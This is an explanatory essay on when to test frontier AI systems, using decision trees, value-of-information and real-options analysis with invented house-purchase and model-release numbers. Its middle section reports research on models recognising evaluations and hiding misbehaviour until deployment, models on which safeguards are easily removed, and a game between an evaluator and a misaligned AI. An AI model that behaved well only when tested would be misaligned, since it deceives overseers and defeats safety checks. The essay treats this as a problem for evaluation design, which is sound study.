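# When to check frontier AI: value-of-information and real-options models

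## What is being decided when a check on frontier AI is timed?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose" for systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks, such as writing code, summarising scientific papers or operating a computer. The same abilities can help an attacker write malware, and in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Developers, governments and independent testers therefore run checks on these systems.

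A check is any test, review or approval step whose result can stop, delay or change the next step for an AI system. It may be a set of virology exam questions, a team hired to try to defeat the system's safeguards, or a regulator's signature. Checks take money and staff time, and while a step waits, people go without its benefits or suffer harms that the system could have helped prevent. Timing a check means choosing which step must wait for its result. The people who run the check know little about the system early on and more later, but by then some of the harm they were looking for may already have happened.

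### Five stages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six steps that overlap and repeat, from data collection to monitoring after release. For deciding when to check a system, five stages are simpler: before training, during training, before internal use, before release and after release.

Before training, only the design, the data, the chips and the developer's earlier models exist. An assessor can test those models, extrapolate from them and look at what the developer has filtered out of the data, but new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and a forecast will miss them. Very little is irreversible at this point, since the developer can still drop the project and lose only the preparations.

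Training starts with a run that lasts weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then alternate between refining the model and testing it. Evaluators can examine partly trained copies along the way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests evaluating models during training as well as after it, to find threats earlier. Developers' commitments to do this can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that will "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training", and gives the company 0% for evaluation frequency because it names no interval in time or computing power. A developer can halt a run and delete the copy, but it cannot recover the money spent on computing.

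The next stage, before internal use, begins when the model is finished and ends when the developer's own staff start using it. Evaluators can now test the model itself instead of a forecast or an unfinished copy. Some effects of internal use are hard to reverse. Developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), so the model's code and findings pass into later systems.

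Internal use then continues for weeks or months before a possible public release, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes. By the stage before release, the developer can draw on that experience, and outside assessors can attack the complete product, including its filters, tools and interface. How far the developer can retreat after release depends greatly on the form the release takes. A company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw access. Publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, is the clearest example of an irreversible step in AI development, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.

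After release, large numbers of people use the system for purposes that no tester thought of, and evidence of real harm can appear for the first time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts this evidence into data on where customers have integrated the model, data on how people use the resulting applications, and incident reports; most of it reaches outsiders only when companies volunteer it. Withdrawing the system at this stage cannot undo harm already done, and businesses that have rebuilt their work around it will resist losing it.

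Knowledge does not improve smoothly from one stage to the next. Developers' tests of a finished model measure what it can do rather than the risk it poses, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a check can miss a dangerous capability it was designed to find.

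How much outsiders can see also varies between stages, and they see little during internal use. The version a company uses internally may have stronger capabilities or fewer safety filters than the one it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts internal use with release, after which public scrutiny exposes problems and companies often respond. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address the risks of internal use, but much of the technical literature still concentrates on release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and finds that many of those written about AI alignment either cover only deployment or treat development in limited detail. It compares them with aerospace engineering, where testing engine parts against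 birdstrikes is one step in a safety argument that covers the product's whole life.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to act on a new technology is older than AI. David Collingridge gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to steer in its early years, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify steering it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. Changing the car's design would have been simple in 1908, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but roads, suburbs and industries had grown up around the car. Collingridge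 used the term entrenchment for the way other technologies come to depend on an existing one, so that changing it means changing them too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same bind for governments and calls it the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, their measures may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected in the meantime.

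Some technologies have been controlled successfully in past decades, so the dilemma does not hold literally. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, finds that control has worked best for three kinds of risk: those from new technologies that do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant; those from technologies with precaution built into their equipment and routines, such as nuclear power and civil aviation; and those that come from research itself rather than from a technology already in wide use. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends on how people react to an innovation, and where the technology is diffuse and its capabilities are poorly defined.

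General-purpose AI seems to be one of the hard cases for knowledge, but the picture is more mixed for control. The article attributes the success of nuclear safety partly to the small number of facilities and the competence of the organisations that run them. A frontier model that has not left its developer's data centres is in a roughly similar position, but that advantage shrinks when the model is released and disappears once its weights are public.

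Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The five stages supply some of this detail. At each stage, a developer knows somewhat more than before and can undo somewhat less, which suggests that it rarely has to choose between knowing nothing and being unable to act. Croy makes the general point that most technologies fall between these extremes, where people can predict some consequences with some reliability.

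Collingridge looked for his own way out in decision theory, the formal study of choice. Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, where the chooser can attach probabilities to the outcomes, from decisions under ignorance, where the chooser cannot even list every outcome. Collingridge held that people make choices about new technology under ignorance, so they cannot follow the usual advice to maximise expected gain. He recommended choices that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage and costs little to put right. He called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly. Releasing an AI system to a small group of users first, and to everyone later, follows the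 same logic.

Croy's objection to Collingridge bears directly on the timing of checks. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and deciding how much to buy requires at least a rough estimate of how likely mistakes are and how bad they would be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. If errors will be rare or trivial, money spent on the ability to reverse course is wasted. When time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible path may be more reasonable. Croy concludes that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct, and that the case for preferring them grows with the evidence that failure would be severe.

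### Working backwards from the last decision

If rough estimates are available, expected value is the standard way to use them. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A decision tree sets out the choices and chance events in the order they occur, and the chooser solves it backward. The chooser finds the best choice at the last decision, replaces that decision with the value of the best choice, and then moves back one step.

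In this invented example, a buyer is considering a house. If the house is sound, it is worth £30,000 more to the buyer than its price. If it has a serious structural fault, repairs turn the purchase into a £70,000 loss. One in five houses of this type has the fault, so buying straight away has an expected value of 0.8 × £30,000 − 0.2 × £70,000 = £10,000. Walking away has a value of zero, so a buyer with only these two choices should buy.

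Now suppose a survey costs £1,000. The surveyor issues a warning for nine out of ten faulty houses and mistakenly for one out of ten sound ones. Of 100 such houses, 20 are faulty and 80 are sound, and the survey results are as follows.

| Surveyor's report | Houses | Faulty among them | Average result of buying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74 | 2 | gain of £27,300 | buy |
| Warning | 26 | 18 | loss of £39,200 | walk away |

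The buyer starts with the last decision, which comes after the report, and plans to buy if the report is clean and walk away if it contains a warning. The report is clean 74% of the time, so the surveyed purchase is worth 0.74 × £27,300, or about £20,200. Subtracting the survey fee leaves £19,200, compared with £10,000 for buying unseen, so the buyer should pay for the survey.

The 20% chance of a fault before the survey is the prior. The posterior is the chance after the report, which is 69% after a warning (18 houses in 26) and just under 3% after a clean report (2 in 74). For an AI system, the prior is the probability, estimated before a check, that the system is dangerous, and the posterior is that probability updated on the result. A buyer can take a prior from records of similar houses, but frontier AI has no comparable record, so the prior for a new model rests on judgement.

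An accurate survey can still be worth nothing. Suppose that only one house in 100 has the fault. A warning raises the probability from 1% to about 8%, but buying still brings an average gain of about £21,700. The buyer would buy the house whatever the surveyor wrote, so the fee is wasted. The fee is also wasted if the report arrives after the buyer has signed a binding contract, because even an alarming report can no longer change the decision.

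Two methods build on this kind of tree. Value-of-information analysis estimates the value of what a check can reveal. In the example, the survey raises the buyer's expected value from £10,000 to £20,200, so it is worth paying up to £10,200 for it. Real-options analysis estimates the value of keeping a costly and hard-to-reverse step open until more is known. Suppose another bidder is waiting, and the seller will reserve the house for two weeks only if the buyer makes a non-refundable payment. The buyer can either commit today, for an expected £10,000, or reserve the house and have it surveyed, for an expected £19,200 less the payment. The reservation is therefore worth up to £9,200. It would be worth nothing if no survey or other news could arrive in those two weeks, and the survey would be worth nothing if the other bidder took the house before the surveyor came.

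An AI developer's tree has more decisions in a row: whether to start a training run, continue it, use the model in-house, release it and later withdraw it. Working backwards means beginning with withdrawal. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it and so avoid some of the loss from a mistaken release. A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, so release is its last decision and much more depends on the check before it. A check before training adds less if a reliable check before release will follow and the developer will act on its result. If the developer would release a finished model whatever the later check found, that check is worth as little as a survey after the contract, and an earlier one may be the only check that can change a decision.

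## How much is a safety test worth?

The survey in the house example was worth £10,200 because its result could stop a bad purchase. The same steps give the value of a safety test for an AI model. They require a payoff for each outcome, a prior, and the test's detection and false-alarm rates. The detection rate is the share of dangerous systems that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe systems that it flags. The house surveyor's rates were 90% and 10%.

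### Perfect and imperfect information

The method dates from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out how much a business should pay for a statistical experiment before making a decision. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed the idea for engineers. Howard argued that probabilities alone cannot show what information is worth, because that also depends on the consequences of the decision.

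Perfect information means knowing the true state of the world for certain. Someone who has it can pick the best action for each state, while someone who lacks it must pick the one action that does best on average. The value of perfect information is the gap between the two:

$$V_{\text{perfect}} = E\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

Here u(a,θ) is the payoff of action a when the true state is θ, E is an average over the possible states, and max picks the action with the highest payoff. A real test gives imperfect information. It produces a result z, which moves the probabilities without settling them, and its value is:

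$$V_{\text{test}} = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a E\left[u(a,\theta)\mid z\right] - \max_a E\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

This formula expresses the house calculation. It averages the payoff of the best action after each result, then subtracts the payoff the chooser could expect without the test.

Neither value includes the cost of the test. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract that at the end and call the remainder the "expected net gain of sampling". The subtraction makes sense only if the cost of testing and the consequences of the decision are measured in the same unit, which need not be money. In their example, a clinic director considering a new drug can measure everything in patients cured, and subtract the cures missed because of the experiment. For an AI model, the unit is much harder to agree on because it has to cover lost benefits, delay and possible disaster.

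Leaving cost aside, a test is never worth less than zero, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state a stronger theorem: if evidence is free and might change a final decision, it is strictly better to look at it before deciding. Tests on AI models take time and money, so the theorem does not justify every test, but it does mean that any argument against a useful test has to be about cost or delay.

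### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must release or withhold it. The model has a 4% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, while withholding it gives 0. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary, but they represent gains and losses to society as a whole, not only to the developer.

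Releasing the model untested has an expected value of 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6, so a developer with no test would release it. Release stops being worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 10/210, or about 4.8%, only slightly above the 4% assumed here.

With perfect information, the developer would release the model if it was safe and withhold it otherwise, for an expected payoff of 9.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.6 − 1.6 = 8. Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same figure by valuing each possible discovery separately. Learning that the model is safe is worth nothing, because the developer would have released it anyway. Learning that it is dangerous avoids a loss of 200, and this happens 4% of the time.

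Suppose the developer has a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 40 are dangerous and 960 are safe.

| Test result | Models | Dangerous among them | Average result of release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 872 | 8 | gain of 8.07 | release |
| Flag | 128 | 32 | loss of 42.5 | withhold |

A clean result comes up 87.2% of the time, so the expected value of the decision with the test is 0.872 × 8.07 = 7.04. The developer could expect 1.6 without the test, so the test is worth 5.44 before its own cost and delay. All of that value comes from flags, because a clean result leaves the developer's plan unchanged. Flags come up 12.8% of the time and avoid an average loss of 42.5, and 0.128 × 42.5 = 5.44. If fees and delay came to 6, the developer should skip the test, even though it is informative.

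The test's value depends on its detection rate, s, and its false-alarm rate, f. Each flag on a dangerous model saves 200, and 4% of models are dangerous, so detection adds 8s. Each flag on a safe model loses 10, and 96% of models are safe, so false alarms subtract 9.6f. The test is worth 8s − 9.6f, or 8s − 0.96 when the false-alarm rate stays at 10%.

| Detection rate | Probability of danger after a flag | Value of the test |
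|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.4% | 7.04 |
| 80% | 25.0% | 5.44 |
| 60% | 20.0% | 3.84 |
| 40% | 14.3% | 2.24 |
| 20% | 7.7% | 0.64 |
| 12% | 4.8% | 0 |
| 10% | 4.0% | 0 |

The value reaches zero at a detection rate of 12%, not at 0%. At 12%, a flag raises the probability of danger from 4% only to the break-even point of 4.8%. Below that, releasing a flagged model still has a positive expected payoff, so a developer who believes these numbers would release it despite the flag. The formula gives a negative figure there, but the developer can avoid that loss by ignoring the test, which makes its value zero. Whatever the developer spent on it is gone. (If the prior were above 4.8%, the developer would withhold an untested model, and only a clean result could change the decision.)

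*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises testers to specify which decisions depend on a test before they build it. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model and a policymaker deciding whether to require stricter access controls have different payoffs, and so different break-even points. The same result could therefore matter a great deal to the policymaker and not at all to the laboratory.

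Raiffa and Schlaifer show that extra evidence is never worth more than the expected loss that remains after the evidence already planned. In the example, the remaining loss is 8 − 5.44 = 2.56, made up of 1.6 from dangerous models that pass and 0.96 from safe models that the developer withholds, so even a perfect second test is worth at most 2.56.

Testers can often raise the detection rate by flagging models on weaker evidence, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. In the example, each extra percentage point of detection raises the test's value by 0.08, and each extra point of false alarms lowers it by 0.096. Moving from 80% detection and 10% false alarms to 95% and 20% would raise the value slightly, to 5.68, while moving to 90% and 25% would lower it to 4.8. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and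 burdening companies for no reason. It leaves the development of reliable tests that do not depend on heavy conservatism to future work.

### How accurate are real tests?

A surveyor's detection rate is easy to check, since later owners find the faults the survey missed. Measuring an AI safety test's detection rate would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. As a partial substitute, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists earlier examples with hidden objectives or with deceptive behaviour that survived safety training. A test's success at finding planted faults gives some idea of its detection rate, but nobody knows whether faults that arise naturally are easier or harder to find.

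In the absence of measured rates, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a formal model of testing. They place danger on a single scale and give each stretch of the scale a sensitivity, which reflects how well tests cover it. The evaluators' estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test reveals. Tests aimed above the model's true level always fail. If sensitivity has a constant value k, the chance of catching a model that lies a distance d beyond the danger threshold is:

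$$s = 1 - e^{-kd}$$

A model that has only just crossed the threshold is the hardest to catch. Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. At those values, the stronger tests have an 86% chance of catching a model one unit past the threshold, and the weaker tests have a 39% chance. If danger grows by one unit per period, the stronger tests detect the crossing after half a period on average. The weaker tests take about one and a half periods and miss it in just under 10% of cases.

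Coverage matters as much as sensitivity. When the same researchers assume that testing becomes very weak above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to 40% for the weaker tests and from almost nothing to about 10% for the stronger ones. When they also move the threshold above the point where testing weakens, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. With a detection rate below 20%, a test in the base example would be worth less than 0.64.

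Bova and colleagues say that these are illustrations. The model also leaves out false alarms, which makes poor tests look more valuable than they are. Without false alarms, the value in the base example is 8s, so any detection rate above zero has some value and the 12% cut-off disappears. They suggest including false alarms as one extension of the model.

They list motivated reasoning as one barrier to good testing. They describe staff on a tight deadline dismissing the first warnings as false positives and putting their effort into justifying the dismissal. This doesn't change the detection rate, but in the example, a test is worth nothing if the developer releases flagged models, even if it catches every dangerous one.

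#### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A test can only flag what the model does during the test. Drawing out a model's full abilities, called elicitation, takes skilled prompting, suitable tools and many attempts. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier systems' abilities depend on context, prompting, the tools connected to them and the other software they work with. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that tests can give only a lower bound on risk, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do.

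Errors of this kind let dangerous models pass but give testers no reason to flag safe ones, so they lower s and leave f unchanged. If the 80% test works only when elicitation succeeds, and elicitation succeeds for three in four dangerous models, the detection rate drops to 60% and the value of the test falls from 5.44 to 3.84.

Testing the wrong version of a model has the same effect. Bowen and colleagues distinguish the model before its developer adds safeguards from the model with them. They report that Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded version, while its cloud platform let customers train the model further on their own data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Independent testers, including METR and the UK's AI safety institute, also worked mostly with safeguarded versions. Bowen and colleagues' review covers models from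 2024, and companies' practice may have changed since. The problem remains, because a model that refuses dangerous requests during a test will count as safe even if someone can remove the refusals afterwards.

#### Models that recognise a test

According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models do well above chance when asked whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. This is a problem if models behave differently in the two settings, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, as direct evidence that they do. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, the result is hard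 to dismiss as a mere correlation.

Other evidence is more mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to change their awareness of testing, and found that the size and even the direction of the effects varied by model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing stated awareness of testing had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) compared eight large models on a benchmark of harmful requests and found that all of them changed their behaviour, to varying degrees, when they seemed to be under evaluation.

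Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) report that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. An evaluator who reads the model's reasoning and discards every run that mentions being tested could therefore still get misleading results.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats the problem as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The AI's payoff is 0 if the evaluator does not deploy it and 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment. An AI that can tell a test from deployment behaves well during the test and takes its preferred action once deployed, so its payoff is 1 and the test's detection rate is zero. In a well-designed test, the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested or deployed, so it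 has to follow the same policy in both cases.

If we also assume that a misaligned AI gets nothing from behaving well after deployment, we can calculate the gain from such a design. An AI that misbehaves with probability q each time has an expected payoff of (1 − q) × q, because it must pass the test and then misbehave. This payoff is highest at q = ½, where it equals ¼. The evaluator then catches the AI half the time, and an AI that passes misbehaves only half the time after deployment. A single indistinguishable test therefore removes three quarters of what the AI could have gained without one.

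In the base example, test awareness lowers the test's value only to the extent that dangerous models recognise the test and hide. If half of them do, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40% and the test's value from 5.44 to 2.24. The detection rate falls below the 12% cut-off if more than 85% hide. Awareness might also make safe models look more careful and so reduce false alarms, but halving the false-alarm rate to 5% adds only 0.48 to the test's value.

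The losses compound, so if elicitation succeeds for three dangerous models in four, and half of those recognise the test and hide, the detection rate falls to 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30%. The test is then worth 1.44, about a quarter of its original value. A clean result is also much less reassuring, since it lowers the probability of danger only from 4% to 3.1%, whereas the original test lowered it to 0.9%.

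#### Raters, stale results and vague reports

Evidence on false alarms is thinner. One source of them is that developers test for capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. A test can measure a model's knowledge of virology perfectly and still raise a false alarm if nobody could turn that knowledge into harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capabilities are easier to measure and estimates of risk are still highly unreliable.

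Human judgement adds its own errors. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The agent's raw scores stopped improving when the stricter one joined, but its reliability, adjusted for reviewer differences, rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. The study measured reliability rather than danger, and covered only one firm. Still, the effect of a strict reviewer was larger than the whole improvement, and a safety test that depends on human graders could flag a safe model because a grader was strict.

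They also found that test results become outdated. The agent's reliability changed between the updates the firm had logged, and after about five weeks the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. They call this estimate imprecise because it rests on a few sudden changes. For a firm that tests a deployed system repeatedly, their model implies that, under certain conditions, the best interval between tests grows with the square root of a test's cost and shrinks with the square root of the system's rate of drift. A test that costs four times as much should therefore happen half as often.

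Even an accurate result is hard to use if the report leaves out how the testers got it. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought it intolerable for scientific publications to report an experiment in a way that prevents readers from recovering the data they need for their own decisions, such as by stating only that a result was significant. Many safety reports on AI models have the same flaw. Bowen and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, for which the public account of its chemical, biological and nuclear tests was one sentence saying that the company had not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actors' abilities. Outsiders cannot use that sentence to update a 4% prior, because it omits how likely the tests were to catch a dangerous model and which version Meta tested.

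### Tests as a guide to repairs

The base example gives the developer only two choices, release or withhold. In practice, a bad result usually leads to more work on the model. Koessler and colleagues write that in other industries, a company that estimates a risk above the threshold usually adds safety measures and repeats the assessment. Flags are then useful for more than stopping a release, because the developer can learn from them what to fix.

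Suppose that a flag shows the developer where the fault is, and that a repair leaves a safe model but takes work and delay that reduce its value by 4. A repaired model is worth 10 − 4 = 6, compared with 0 for a withheld one. The flag comes up 12.8% of the time, so the option to repair adds 0.128 × 6 = 0.77 and raises the test's value from 5.44 to 6.21. Wrongly flagging a safe model now loses 4 instead of 10.

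The test is worth less if the developer can make the same repair without it, for example by putting the same filter on every model. Repairing untested models is worth 6, compared with 1.6 for releasing them as they are. The test adds only 1.81 to the 6, for a total of 7.81, by sparing most safe models an unnecessary repair. A repair option raises the value of a test if the repair depends on the test's findings, but an inexpensive general repair lowers it.

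Zhang and Esposito prove a similar result for deployed systems. If the firm cannot change its repairs in response to what a test reveals, the test has no value, and its cost makes it a net loss. Between the extremes of no capacity for repairs and unlimited free capacity, the findings help the firm choose which faults to fix. If there are two possible faults and time to fix only one, knowing which is worse is worth the difference between them. They derive these results from their model, not from the interview data.

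Testing a model both with and without its safeguards gives the developer options beyond releasing or withholding it. Bowen and colleagues describe four combinations of results, each pointing to a different repair or form of release.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even with published weights |
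| No dangerous abilities found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but safeguards need strengthening before a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities found | Refuses dangerous requests | Restricted access may be safe; the weights must stay secret and need protection from theft |
| Dangerous abilities found | Often complies | Stronger safeguards must come before any release |

The test in the second row is useful even though it does not change the current release. If a harmless model has weak refusals, the developer learns that its next model, which may not be harmless, could have them too. The base example leaves out the value of this warning because it ends with a single decision.

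How much of this extra value a developer gains depends on its engineers as well as its testers. Zhang and Esposito suggest checking how long findings wait for someone to act on them. If the wait is long, repair work is the bottleneck, and the next pound is better spent on engineers than on another test. If engineers act on findings as soon as they arrive, more testing is probably the better use of the money.

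## When does irreversibility make waiting pay?

In the base example, the developer had to make a single, immediate decision about release, but real developers can usually wait. A developer that keeps a model private today can release it in three months, when it may know more about the model, but it cannot take back published weights. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes the same two features in most business investment. A firm cannot recover the money it spends, but it can delay spending until it knows more about prices and costs.

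### Preserving land until more is known

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article by Claude Henry from the same year showed how these features change decisions about the environment. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) later restated the argument for a tract of land and two periods. In the first period, a government either develops the land permanently or preserves it and chooses again in the second period, after learning what development and preservation are worth.

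Cost-benefit analysts used to replace unknown future values with their averages, and Fisher admits that he did too. This gives the right value for developing land now, because later information cannot undo the development. It gives too low a value for preserving the land, because it leaves out the government's ability to make a better choice later. Suppose that development in the second period will either gain 10 or lose 10, with equal chances. If the analyst uses the average, the right to develop then is worth nothing. But a government that first finds out which case holds will develop only in the good one, so its expected gain is 5. Ignoring future information therefore makes irreversible development look better, compared with preservation, than it is.

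That 5 is the option value of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing a step for someone who will learn before choosing again, minus the value of postponing it for someone who will not:

$$OV = E\left[\max_a u_{\text{later}}(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E\left[u_{\text{later}}(a,\theta)\right]$$

Here u_later(a,θ) is the payoff of taking action a after the wait when the true state is θ. The formula has the same structure as the one for perfect information, but it uses the payoffs that remain after the delay and applies only if the chooser has not yet taken the step. Fisher therefore describes the option value as a conditional value of information. Like the value of a test, it is never negative.

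A positive option value is not enough to justify waiting, because waiting also has a downside. Traeger's rule is to take the step now only if its expected value today exceeds the sum of the option value of waiting and the value the step would have if one postponed it and learned nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the early papers as showing that a decision-maker will delay "even when there is a cost to waiting". Taken literally, that is too strong, because a decision-maker will act now if waiting is harmful enough.

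The argument for waiting holds only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis makes the opportunity to learn an explicit condition. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the early papers also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The next section examines whether that holds for AI.

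### Waiting in the base example

Suppose the developer in the base example can hold its model back for one period. The delay reduces the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 8, but by the end of the period the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. It then releases the model only if it is safe, which has a probability of 96%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.96 × 8 = 7.68, compared with 1.6 for an irrevocable release today.

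Now suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, which cuts the loss from a dangerous model from 200 to 20. Releasing now is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 8.8, and waiting is still worth 7.68, so the developer should release. The two choices are worth the same when the loss is 48.

| | Loss of 200 | Loss of 48 | Loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
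| Release now | 1.6 | 7.68 | 8.8 |
| Decide one period later, having learned nothing | 0 | 5.76 | 6.88 |
| Option value of waiting | 7.68 | 1.92 | 0.8 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 7.68 | 7.68 | 7.68 |

The last row is the sum of the two rows above it, as in Traeger's rule. Delay loses a fifth of 9.6, or 1.92. By waiting, the developer learns enough to avoid the whole loss from a dangerous model. Since 4% of models are dangerous, waiting breaks even when that loss is 48. The same model can therefore be worth delaying if its developer plans to publish the weights, and worth releasing immediately if the developer plans to host it. Immediate hosted release is better only if the developer notices the harm and acts while the loss is still small. If the developer withdraws the model late and the loss reaches 60, it should have delayed the hosted release too.

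The example also shows how ignoring the option to wait leads to the wrong choice. With a loss of 200, a now-or-never calculation leads the developer to release the model whenever the probability of danger, p, is below about 4.8%. If the developer can wait, immediate release is best only below about 1%, the point at which the expected benefit lost by waiting, 2 × (1 − p), equals the expected loss avoided, 200p. Between 1% and 4.8%, the now-or-never calculation therefore leads the developer to release the model when waiting would be better. Above 4.8%, it leads the developer to abandon the model when waiting would still be worthwhile. At a prior of 10%, for example, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because there is a 90% chance that the developer will find the model safe.

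These figures assume that waiting reveals the truth. If the developer instead gets the result of the 80% test from the previous section, waiting is worth 0.864 × 8 − 0.008 × 200 = 5.31, which still beats 1.6. But the break-even loss rises from 48 to 84, so a less accurate check justifies waiting for fewer models. It also justifies only a shorter wait. With a loss of 200, a developer that will learn the truth should be willing to lose up to 83% of the benefit by waiting, but only 63% if it relies on the 80% test. A pause that brings no information is worth 0, compared with 1.6 for releasing immediately.

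Delay is much harder to justify when the most a decision-maker can lose is the price of the project. Traeger describes an investment that costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or 0, for an expected net gain of 1. Waiting reveals the payoff and lets the investor avoid spending 1 on a project that pays nothing, so it is worth 1.5 before discounting. The investor should wait only if delay destroys less than a third of that value. The developer in the base example can tolerate much more delay because the loss from a dangerous model is 20 times the gain from a safe one.

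Readers of a published option value also need to know which definition it uses. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) defines it as the net gain from being able to wait, which is 7.68 − 1.6 = 6.08 in the base example. Traeger shows that this measure equals quasi-option value only in special cases, although Fisher had argued that the two were the same. A positive value on Dixit and Pindyck's definition means that waiting is better, but quasi-option value can be positive even when immediate release is better, as with the 0.8 in the last column of the table.

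### When uncertainty never ends

In the two-period examples, all the information arrives on one date. Dixit and Pindyck also model an investment whose value keeps changing while the firm waits. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive a project worth V. This value changes randomly, with volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The interest rate is r, and the payout rate δ is the income, as a share of V, that the firm gives up each year it waits.

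Before the firm invests, the right to invest has a value of its own, which takes the form A × V^β. The exponent β is the positive solution of an equation that balances the expected growth in the value of this right against the interest rate:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + (r-\delta)\beta - r = 0$$

At the best moment to invest, V*, two things must be true. The right must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so A × V*^β = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate, because otherwise the firm could gain by moving slightly earlier or later, so β × A × V*^(β−1) = 1. Combining the two conditions gives the rule:

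$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\, I$$

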